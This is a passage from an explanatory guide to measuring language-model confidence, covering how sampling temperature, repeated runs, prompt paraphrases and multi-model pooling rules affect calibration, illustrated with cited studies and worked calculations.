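At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software always picks the most likely token. Twenty runs then all give the same answer, whether the model's probability for "yes" was 0.51 or 0.99.

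If the right probability were 0.6, correcting the model's 0.90 would require a temperature of about 5.4. If it were 0.97, the temperature would be about 0.63. We can't tell from the 0.90 alone which temperature is right; that requires labels. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) used 40,000 two-choice questions about latitude with known answers and found that the best temperature for Gemma 3 12B was 3.3, which turns 0.99 into 0.80. This temperature was applied to the finished scores, a method called *temperature scaling*, and not to the generation of text. Neither temperature scaling nor changing the sampling temperature can move a yes-or-no probability across 0.5, so neither helps when the model favours the wrong answer.

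High temperatures also fail in practice because the vocabulary contains far more than two tokens. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.90, "no" has 0.0999, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.0001 equally. At temperature 2, about 71 per cent of draws would be one of the other tokens.

Many systems avoid such nonsense by discarding unlikely tokens, but this can distort a frequency in the other direction. A *top-p* setting of 0.95 keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 95 per cent. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the settings that developers recommend, in one case a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. If the software applies temperature before top-p, these settings raise a "yes" probability of 0.90 to 0.975 and then discard "no", so the model answers "yes" in every run. Any initial probability above about 0.85 would also become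 a sample frequency of 1.

If you can read the token probabilities, you don't need to sample a one-token answer. One reading at temperature 1 is enough, and the formula gives the answer's frequency at any other temperature.

### Temperature with reasoning and stated numbers

When a model reasons before answering, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, perhaps thousands of them. The frequency of "yes" is an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might follow, so no simple formula relates it to temperature.

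Suppose the model can begin its reasoning about the research agent in three ways, and the first token determines which. With probability 0.4 it begins with recent failures and always concludes "no". It begins with benchmark trends or staff reports with probability 0.3 each, and in both cases always concludes "yes". At temperature 1, 60 per cent of runs end in "yes". At 0.5 the figure is 53 per cent, and at 0 it is zero, because the most likely opening leads to "no". Lowering the temperature has reversed the majority answer, which can't happen when the model answers yes or no in a single token.

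A token probability read at the end of such a run is also misleading. After writing an argument for "no", the model will give "no" a probability near 1, even if most other runs would have ended in "yes".

When a model states a probability, temperature mainly changes how widely the numbers scatter. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model writes 70, 75 or 80 per cent with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Raising the temperature to 2 moves the mean only from 75.5 to 75.3, while the standard deviation rises from 3.5 to 3.8 points. At temperature 0 the model writes 75 every time.

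If token probabilities are available, one can average over the possible numbers directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fixes the text up to "0." and reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. Each digit counts as the midpoint of its range, so 7 counts as 0.75. If 7 has a probability of 0.6 and 8 has 0.4, the result is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.79. This only partly replaces repeated runs, because it leaves out any variation in the reasoning before the number.

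### What happens when researchers vary the temperature

Sarfati and colleagues ran the most informative temperature sweep for forecasts. They asked Eternis-Forecaster 8B to answer 296 open-ended questions about events, such as where a court would hold a hearing. They ran each question ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, for a total of 29,600 responses.

As the temperature rose, agreement, the share of a question's runs that gave its most common answer, fell from 66 to 30 per cent, and the average number of different answers per question rose from 1.9 to 3.5. The mean stated probability stayed near 50 per cent. Accuracy stayed near 37 per cent up to a temperature of about 1.6, then dropped to 33 per cent at 2.0, where 8 per cent of responses no longer contained an answer in the required format. The model was overconfident throughout, with an expected calibration error (ECE)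 between 0.11 and 0.15.

Changing the temperature therefore had almost no effect on the calibration of the stated probabilities. It had a large effect on agreement, which was far above the accuracy of single runs at the lowest temperature and slightly below it at the highest. Average agreement would match average accuracy at some temperature in between, but finding that temperature requires labels, and matching the averages wouldn't guarantee calibration. The experiment covers one small model. Yes-or-no questions also leave less room for disagreement, because the most common answer always has at least half of the votes.

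Other evidence also suggests that stated probabilities are stable. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* found that scores changed little with temperature, and *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports largely consistent ratings of climate statements over repeated runs at temperature 1. Reasoning may also matter less than expected. When Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answer without reasoning, its mean stated probabilities on the main test set had a rank correlation of 0.90 with those it gave after reasoning.

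In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how nine models put given probabilities into words. Each prompt contained 100 sampled risk estimates, and the model had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. They used ten temperatures from 0 to 0.9 and ran every case ten times. For most models, a higher temperature made word choice much less consistent and slightly raised the calibration score.

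That small gain is weak evidence for higher temperatures. Unlike ECE, the score measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for larger quantities, and it penalises models that leave some of the phrases unused. More random sampling makes a model use more of the phrases, which can raise the score by itself.

Temperature had no visible effect on GPT-5.4, the strongest of the nine models, and its choices were perfectly consistent in both tasks. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty (0.57 with a different measure of certainty). A strong model can therefore give the same poor answer in all ten runs.

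Temperature matters much more for sample frequencies. Radharapu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1.5 with their judges and found the worst calibration at 0. If a judge's runs are all identical, every frequency is 1, so a judge that is right 64 per cent of the time has an ECE of 0.36. For most models the best value was about 0.7. They needed labels to find this value, and even at this setting the frequencies on one benchmark were too high for the Llama models and too low for the Qwen models.

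Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, measured how often the most common answer to mathematics problems was right. With enough runs, accuracy was often highest at a temperature near 1, even though single responses became less accurate as the temperature rose. With few runs, the best temperature was lower, because when answers are more scattered, it takes more runs for the most common one to stabilize. Step-by-step reasoning also widened the gap between the top two answers.

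They later built a method that lowers the temperature when the early votes are close and raises it when one answer is well ahead. This improved accuracy, but it would be a bad way to estimate a probability, because a sample frequency should reflect how close the vote is. Lowering the temperature can turn 11 votes out of 20 into 18.

### Choosing the settings

For stated probabilities, the provider's default temperature is usually fine. It mainly needs changing when it is 0, because that setting hides the variation between runs. Every run should give the probability of the same claim. Otherwise, "no, with 80 per cent confidence" would enter the average as 0.8 instead of 0.2.

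For sample frequencies, it is better to set the temperature explicitly, between 0.7 and 1, and to switch off top-p if possible. A temperature of 1 has the clearest meaning because the runs then draw from the model's own probabilities, while 0.7 has some support from the judge experiments. The temperature should be chosen before seeing any answers, because otherwise it is too easy to keep adjusting it until the frequency looks right.

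The number of runs needed depends on whether you measure a sample frequency or a mean stated probability. The standard error of a sample frequency p from n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of a mean stated probability is the standard deviation between runs divided by √n. The table assumes a frequency near 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.06 for the stated probability.

| Runs | Standard error, sample frequency | Standard error, mean stated probability |
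|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Five to ten runs are therefore enough for most stated probabilities. Radharapu and colleagues saw little gain in calibration beyond ten runs for frequencies too, but they averaged over thousands of judgments, so errors in individual frequencies partly canceled. Someone with a single important question doesn't have that advantage and should take at least 40 runs. Jawad and Caragea put the usual range at 10 to 40.

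The report should give the model version, the full prompt, the temperature and any top-p setting, the number of runs and how many failed. For stated probabilities it should add the mean, standard deviation and range, for example "mean 0.72, standard deviation 0.06, range 0.60 to 0.80, ten runs at temperature 1, none failed". For frequencies it should give the raw count, such as "20 out of 20" rather than "1.0", so that readers can see the sample size. A model that answers "no" in 14 per cent of runs will still answer "yes" in all 20 runs about 5 per cent of the time.

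A small spread does not guarantee a small error. Nearly 3,000 responses at each temperature gave a very precise estimate of Eternis-Forecaster's average stated probability, but that average was still about 13 percentage points too high.

If a provider offers no temperature control, stated probabilities are safer to use than sample frequencies because they depend less on the hidden temperature. Each run should be a separate conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Sample frequencies are harder to interpret. If a one-token answer had a frequency of 0.90, its probability at temperature 1 would be 0.75 if the hidden temperature were 0.5, and 0.988 if it were 2. One can still report the frequency as a count of the model's answers, with the date, because the provider may change the temperature without notice.

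## Averaging over prompts, roles and repeated runs

Repeated runs of one prompt show how much a model's answer varies for that wording. A different wording of the same question may produce a different answer, and there is often no good reason to prefer one over the other. A *prompt ensemble* therefore averages one model's answers across several wordings of the question or several assigned roles.

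Even the strongest models answer easy questions inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The tasks come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of tasks correctly on a single try. But on average, they answered all four variants correctly on each of four tries in only 86 per cent of groups.

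If the 16 answers in a group were independent, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get 61 per cent of groups fully right (0.97¹⁶). If each variant either always failed or never did, and the four variants failed independently, the figure would be 89 per cent (0.97⁴). The actual figure, 86 per cent, is much closer to the second. A failure tends to recur when the same wording is run again, but Kelly and colleagues found that it only weakly predicts failure on the other variants. They had picked tasks that at least one earlier model got wrong, so wording probably matters less for ordinary easy questions.

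### What an average can remove

Suppose a calibrated forecaster with the same evidence would give a probability of t, and the model's i-th estimate is t + b + eᵢ. Here b is the bias that all the estimates share. The remaining errors eᵢ average zero over many questions, with variance v and correlation r between any two estimates for the same question. The mean of n estimates is off by b plus the mean of the eᵢ. The variance of that second part is

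(1/n²) × [n × v + n(n − 1) × r × v] = v(r + (1 − r)/n)

because there are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances to add up. The expected squared error of the mean is therefore

b² + v(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, only the last term shrinks. Averaging n estimates with correlation r reduces the variance as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent estimates. Adding more estimates can't raise this number above 1/r, which is about 1.67 here. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same result for yes-or-no votes.

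If each estimate has a bias of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the correlation between any two estimates is 0.6, the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 0.141 for one estimate, 0.128 for the mean of ten and 0.126 for the mean of a million.

Real correlations can be higher than 0.6. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models about whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompt conditions. On the test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between judgments of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Across all settings, treating the ten as independent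 would typically have made the reported standard error 2.7 times too small. The sampling settings, a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, probably raised the correlation somewhat by discarding unlikely answers. Using different models does not remove the limit either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were worth only about two independent votes.

Changing the wording helps because it moves part of the error from b to v. If we use a single prompt, any bias from its wording is the same in every run, so averaging doesn't remove it. With twenty prompts, these biases differ and partly cancel. Averaging still doesn't remove errors that the model makes however we ask, for example because its training data ended before an important test result.

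### Why agreement is not calibration

The observed variance between estimates for one question averages v(1 − r), which excludes the bias and the error that the estimates share. In the example above, the ten estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.06 and their mean would have a standard error of 0.02, but the typical error is 0.13. A low spread therefore shows only that the model's answer is stable.

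*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models with human survey respondents. One model, Scout, repeated its answers about 93 per cent of the time but agreed with both of two opposing personality statements about 21 per cent of the time. This need not be a logical contradiction, since a person can be outgoing at work and shy at parties. On a separate set of questions about values, humans gave the same answer to different paraphrases about 85 per cent of the time, Scout about 90 per cent and the other eight models 100 per cent. An ensemble made only of paraphrases would have shown no spread for those eight models.

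Taking a majority vote can even reduce accuracy. *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proves that as independent runs accumulate, the most common answer becomes almost certainly right if the model gives the correct answer more often than its most frequent wrong answer, and almost certainly wrong if it doesn't. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 45 per cent of runs, the majority of 101 runs is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 runs is right less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

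Across many questions, agreement does carry some information. In one experiment, Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues had 50 copies of Llama 3 70B multiply numbers without showing their work, and accepted an answer only if enough copies gave it. As they raised the required number of votes, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 61 to 88 per cent. About one in eight answers that passed a strict vote was still wrong, and the researchers could measure this only because they knew the correct products.

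### Building a prompt ensemble

*Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version of the method, called CAPE. It paraphrases the prompt template or permutes the answer options. CAPE needs no further training, and it significantly improved the calibration of instruction-tuned models. According to *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), such methods assume that an answer the model is sure of should stay the same when the question is rephrased, while one that depends on surface cues should fluctuate.

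Consider again the claim that a research agent will complete at least 100 of 200 tasks:

| Variation | Example | What a change in the answer would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "finishes 100 or more of the 200 tasks" | Sensitivity to particular words |
| Reversed framing | "fails at most 100 of the 200 tasks" | A different response to talk of success and of failure |
| Negation | "completes fewer than 100 of the 200 tasks" | A tendency to agree with whatever the prompt asserts |
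| Reordered options | "no or yes" instead of "yes or no" | A preference for the first or last option |
| Expert role | "You are an engineer who audits AI agents" | Dependence on an assumed point of view |

The reversed question has the same answer as the original, so its probability goes into the average unchanged. The negated question has the opposite answer, so we must first subtract its probability from 1. Suppose the model gives 0.70 to the claim and 0.44 to its negation. These add up to 1.14 instead of 1. If a tendency to agree has inflated both by the same amount, that amount is 0.07, and averaging 0.70 with 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 gives the corrected figure, 0.63. Averaging removes this bias because it makes the first estimate too high and the second too low. A mistaken belief about the agent would raise the claim's probability and lower the negation's, so both estimates would be too high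 and averaging wouldn't correct them.

Reordering answer options affects some models far more than others. When *Artificial Societies Benchmark* reversed the options in a question about interest in politics, the share choosing a given answer fell by 4.4 percentage points among humans and 10.6 points for Mistral's model. The share changed by half a point or less for models from OpenAI and Qwen.

The number of options also affects accuracy, which is relevant when a question covers several bands of capability at once. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ensemble*, found that three small models averaged 90 per cent accuracy on science questions with two options and 67 per cent with eight. Some of that drop is inevitable, since there are more ways to be wrong. But splitting the eight options into random groups of four and averaging over 20 splits raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 73 to 81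 per cent.

Expert roles are the hardest variation to interpret. Paraphrases are meant to be interchangeable, but a cautious auditor and an optimistic engineer may have reasons to disagree, so the average depends on how many of each we include. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) concludes that answers to multiple-choice questions are unstable under assigned roles. It is best to average role prompts separately from paraphrases. Asking the model to use different methods may not make its errors independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each attempt its own strategy, such as "work backwards", did not help on competition mathematics.

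A person should check every variant, because small edits easily change the question, as when "at least 100" becomes "more than 100". Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of tasks that humans had found easy and discarded 115 because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers or variants that no longer matched the original.

### Effects on calibration

The clearest test of plain averaging comes from robotics. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They used GPT-4o-mini to rephrase each instruction 20 ways, for example changing "pick up the black bowl" to "lift the black bowl". The robot always acted on the original instruction. Before its first movement, the researchers computed a confidence score under each rephrasing from the probabilities of the model's action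 tokens, and averaged the 20 scores. They compared this average with whether the robot succeeded, using 500 simulated trials for each set of tasks.

| Model and task set | ECE, original wording | ECE, average of 20 | Brier score, original wording | Brier score, average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 |
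| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

For OpenVLA, calibration error also generally fell as Zollo and Zemel increased the number of prompts from 1 to 5, 10 and 20. The Brier score improved much less, so averaging brought confidence closer to the success rate but did little to separate the trials that would succeed from those that would fail.

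The other three models gained little or nothing. One likely reason is that averaging mostly corrects overconfidence, because a mean is less extreme than the most extreme scores in it. UniVLA succeeded in 97 per cent of its trials, so it could hardly be overconfident, and most of its calibration error must have been underconfidence.

Averaging also helped with a task closer to judging a capability. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, asked GPT-4o which of two generated images people preferred. They compared a plain average with two methods that weight the prompts using labels. In the Bayesian method, each prompt's weight is proportional to the product of the probabilities it gave to the correct labels. With 20 labels, a prompt that typically gave the correct answer 0.75 gets about four times the weight of one that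 gave it 0.70, since (0.75/0.70)²⁰ ≈ 4. The second method learns separate weights for different kinds of image. These are the results with ten prompts:

| Method | Labels needed | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | None | 0.260 | 0.271 | 66.7% |
| Plain average | None | 0.142 | 0.151 | 80.4% |
| Most accurate single prompt | 20 | 0.127 | 0.152 | 81.2% |
| Bayesian weights | 20 | 0.114 | 0.147 | 81.0% |
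| Weights by kind of image | 20 | 0.091 | 0.135 | 82.0% |

Without labels, both weighted methods give every prompt the same weight, so only the plain average can be computed. It achieved about 70 per cent of the best method's reduction in ECE but still left an average gap of 14 percentage points.

Slyman and colleagues also built pairs of images in which neither image should be preferred, so the ideal confidence was 50 per cent. A random prompt gave an average confidence of 84 per cent, and averaging ten prompts gave 66 per cent. This is a large improvement, but lowering confidence towards 50 per cent in the same way would worsen the calibration of a model whose confident answers were justified.

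### Effects on accuracy

Many studies of repeated runs report only whether the combined answer is right more often. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 score four responses to each of about 1,750 queries on a scale from 1 to 10. A judgement counted as correct only if the best response scored strictly higher than the other three. Averaging eight runs raised accuracy from 71.7 to 81.5 per cent at temperature 1, and from 72.5 to 77.1 per cent at temperature 0. The runs at temperature 0 should have been identical but were not, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware.

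A good part of the gain at temperature 1 may come from breaking ties. With whole-number scores from a single run, 20.4 per cent of queries ended in a tie, compared with 4.5 per cent after averaging eight runs. If every tie had been between the best response and one other, and a coin flip had settled it, accuracy would have been 81.9 per cent with one run and 83.8 per cent with eight, a gain of about 2 points. The benefit beyond tie-breaking is probably between 2 and 10 points.

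None of this measures calibration, because the judges gave scores rather than probabilities. The spread of the scores was also a poor predictor of mistakes. When Lail and Markham used it to tell wrong judgments from right ones, it ranked them correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding one sentence to the instructions about what to look for also raised the accuracy of a single run by 3 points, at almost no cost.

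### Dividing the runs among prompts

With a fixed budget, it is usually better to add prompts than to repeat them. If wording contributes a variance of w and repeated runs a variance of s, the mean over m prompts with k runs each has a variance of w/m + s/(mk), apart from the errors that all prompts share. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.08 between wordings and 0.06 between runs, and we can afford 20 runs:

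| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 20 runs | 0.081 |
| 5 prompts, 4 runs each | 0.038 |
| 10 prompts, 2 runs each | 0.029 |
| 20 prompts, 1 run each | 0.022 |

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared six runs of a trivia question with one run of each of six paraphrases. They report that paraphrasing improved calibration without reducing accuracy. However, they measured how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, which is not calibration.

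Each additional prompt helps less. In the experiment by Slyman and colleagues, the ECE of the plain average was 0.155 with 5 prompts, 0.142 with 10 and 0.133 with 20. For the research agent, a reasonable design would be five wordings and their negations, each with "yes" and "no" in both orders, which makes 20 prompts. Running each prompt twice would also show how much of the spread comes from the wording.

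The report should give the mean for each type of prompt as well as the overall mean. A reader who sees means of 0.68 from the claims and 0.55 from the converted negations can tell that the model tends to agree with the prompt, but could not tell this from an overall mean of 0.62 with a standard error of 0.02.

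## Combining different models

If a model makes the same error however we word the question, averaging over prompts can't remove it. Another model may not make that error, so it can help to use a *model ensemble*, which combines several different models' answers to the same question. How much this helps depends mainly on how many errors the models share, but also on how we combine their probabilities.

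### Three pooling rules

Suppose five models give probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.14, 0.20 and 0.35 that a system has met a capability threshold. Their *mean* is 0.168 and their *median* is 0.14. To get the *log-odds mean*, we convert each probability to log-odds, average them and convert the result back to a probability. The five log-odds are −2.94, −2.20, −1.82, −1.39 and −0.62. Their average is −1.79, which gives a probability of 0.143.

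The rules differ most in how they treat an extreme estimate:

| Panel | Mean | Median | Log-odds mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.168 | 0.14 | 0.143 |
| 0.05 changed to 0.001 | 0.158 | 0.14 | 0.070 |
| 0.35 changed to 0.90 | 0.278 | 0.14 | 0.226 |

The log-odds mean is very sensitive to estimates near 0 or 1. A single estimate of exactly 0 would make it 0, regardless of the other four estimates. The median ignores how extreme an outlier is, which helps if the outlier is a formatting mistake but discards useful information if the outlier reflects information the other models lack.

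The mean comes with a guarantee that needs no labels. If p̄ is the mean of the estimates pᵢ, and y is the outcome coded 0 or 1, then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term is the variance of the estimates, 0.011 for this panel. The mean's squared error is therefore 0.011 lower than the average squared error of the five models, whether or not the system has met the threshold. The best of the five may still have a lower error than the mean. As Douven (2026) warns in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, the formula also does not imply that a more varied panel is more accurate, because the extra variety may come from models with larger errors.

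### When to push an average outward

An average of calibrated forecasts is usually not calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan unified several earlier proofs of this in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011). If forecasters each make perfect use of different information, no weighted average with fixed positive weights makes perfect use of their forecasts taken together.

A coin example from Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, shows why. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it before giving a probability that it is two-headed. A forecaster who sees heads should answer 2/3, and one who sees tails should answer 0. Both are then perfectly calibrated, but if they see different flips, the mean of their forecasts is not:

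| Flips | How often | Mean forecast | Share of coins that are two-headed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 62.5% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| One head, one tail | 25% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Two tails | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |

The mean is too close to the middle in the first two rows. Forecasters often correct this by *extremizing*, which means pushing the average towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. But if both forecasters had seen the same flip and it came up heads, 2/3 would already be the right answer, and extremizing would make it worse. Both forecasts are 2/3 whether the forecasters saw the same flip or different ones, so we can't decide whether to extremize from the forecasts alone.

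The right size of the push also depends on the starting probability, the one that everyone would give before seeing any evidence. If the forecasters' evidence is independent given the truth, the combined log-odds are the starting log-odds plus the amount by which each forecast differs from them. With the coins, the starting log-odds are 0 and each forecast of 2/3 adds 0.69, which gives 1.39, or a probability of 0.8. The same formula gives very different results for the panel of five models:

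| Assumption about the five models | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Same evidence | About 0.14 to 0.17 |
| Independent evidence, starting probability 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Independent evidence, starting probability 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Independent evidence, starting probability 0.1 | 0.46 |

The last row moves towards the middle because three of the five estimates are above 0.1, so on balance the evidence favours the claim. People could reasonably defend any of these starting probabilities for an unprecedented AI system.

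Experience with human forecasters suggests that their average forecast needs less extremizing (moving toward 0 or 1) when they have already shared what they know. The 2014 version of *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* found that the averages of teams of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, often needed little or no extremizing because the team members' forecasts had largely converged. Different language models probably share most of their information too, since they learn from much of the same text and usually get the same evidence in the prompt.

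The case for pushing the average toward 0 or 1 also assumes that the individual forecasts are calibrated. Language models' forecasts are often overconfident, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of five decades of research, notes that plain averaging can improve calibration in that case. An average that would be too cautious for calibrated forecasters may be about right for overconfident ones. Without labels, it is therefore safer to leave the average unadjusted.

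Gneiting and Ranjan observe that when forecasters have different information, the ideal is to combine the evidence itself and make one forecast from all of it. Human experts often can't do this, because some of their evidence is confidential or they can't say what their intuition rests on. With language models, we can at least copy every relevant document into every prompt, which leaves less reason to push the average toward 0 or 1 afterwards.

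### Fifteen models on a prediction market

Douven tested the pooling rules on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The questions covered subjects such as politics, science and technology, and each had at least 75 traders. Fifteen models, from Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6, each gave one probability per question, using a single prompt and no internet search.

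Of the 254 questions, 94 resolved after 1 September 2025, later than the training cutoff of any of the models. Douven used these to compare the rules. Two of the methods learned how to combine the models from the outcomes of 160 earlier questions:

| Method | Labels | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 160 | 0.241 |
| Always answering 0.5 | None | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 160 | 0.264 |
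| Mean | None | 0.313 |
| Median | None | 0.343 |

The log-odds mean did worse than the median. Even the plain mean, the best rule that used no labels, did worse than answering 0.5 to everything. When Douven paired true statements with false ones, the mean was higher for the true one about half the time, as expected by chance. The panel therefore had almost no information about these events but gave confident answers anyway, and moving its average closer to 0 or 1 would have made the score even worse.

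The logistic regression multiplies each model's probability by a fitted weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. It ranked true statements above false ones 63 per cent of the time, so it recovered some information. But most of its 0.072 improvement in Brier score over the mean can be explained by its probabilities being closer to 0.5, since replacing the mean with a constant 0.5 would have improved the score by 0.063. Douven also extracted a simple formula from the neural network, which subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference to a probability. The result is always between 0.27 and 0.73, and the formula's Brier score was 0.243.

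Douven's explanation is that the regression benefits from models whose errors are unlike those of the others. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and −0.08 with its individual accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a high probability from one of those models lowered the combined estimate. The explanation is plausible, but with only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

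The study gives stronger evidence that it is risky to judge models by questions they may have seen. On the original 208 questions, five small models that can run on a personal computer had a combined Brier score 35.8 per cent worse than that of ten larger cloud models. On the 94 clean questions, the gap was only 8.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70 per cent of questions that resolved before its training cutoff and 44 per cent of those that resolved later. Weighting models by their record on old questions may therefore reward memory. Douven's regression had the same problem, because many of its 160 training questions had resolved before some of the models' cutoffs.

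Both groups scored worse than a constant 0.5 on clean questions, so the small gap between them doesn't show that large models are little better at forecasting. Without search, neither group could know much about events after its training. Market prices at the latest cutoff date of any model had a Brier score of 0.132 on the 208 questions, about half the 0.266 for the models' mean. The traders had news that the models lacked, which no pooling rule can supply.

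### Errors that models share

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

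Voting can help someone who has no labels, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help. The 15 models were right 74.6 per cent of the time on average, and the vote beat 11 of them. It lost only to the four strongest, which could not be identified for certain without an answer key. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. Manrique and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they suggest, from the 98.4 per cent figure, that the models together could answer nearly all of the questions.

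Choosing models from different developers did not guarantee independence either. Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they gave the same answers, and the groups matched ability more closely than developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

When models share errors, their unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven developers classified how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected from nine independent judges of the same average accuracy. The labels were the majority views of 100 people, and the set was chosen to include many disputed items, so some of the models' errors may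 be defensible readings. That makes the result more relevant to capability thresholds, whose wording people also dispute.

Numerical estimates have the same problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions and measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high had an error of 1. They split each error into a part that recurred whenever the same model answered the same question and a part that varied between runs.

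The recurring part accounted for about 91 per cent of the variance in the median model. Combining 30 runs of one model therefore reduced its error by only 1.7 per cent. If the runs had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

Combining answers from different models helped somewhat more than combining answers from one model. The errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different ones. By the error formula for averages, 30 answers from one model are therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models to 1.65. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the mixture's error was 6.6 per cent lower than that of teams of copies of one model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate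 model.

In this experiment, the members' average accuracy predicted a five-model mixture's error almost perfectly, while the correlation between their errors barely predicted it. This seems to conflict with Douven's finding that the regression favoured models with unusual errors. One likely reason is that Fortuna and Bertalanič weighted every answer equally, while Douven's regression could give a bad but distinctive model a negative weight. Without labels, nobody knows which weights should be negative, so accuracy is the better guide to choosing members.

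Letting the models discuss their answers did not remove their shared errors. After copies of the same model had exchanged and revised estimates over three rounds, the spread of estimates within a team had fallen by 93 per cent, but the recurring part of the error had barely changed. A panel that agrees after debate can therefore look far more certain without being more accurate. The models in this study had at most 72 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest current models.

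### When weaker models help

Other experiments have found clear gains from larger panels, but most of them used labels to weight the models. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues against discarding weak judges. A judge that is right 30 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions is as informative as one that is right 70 per cent of the time, because we can reverse its answers. Even if a judge is right only half the time, its disagreement with the others may show that a question is difficult. This reasoning is sound as long as we know how reliable each judge is.

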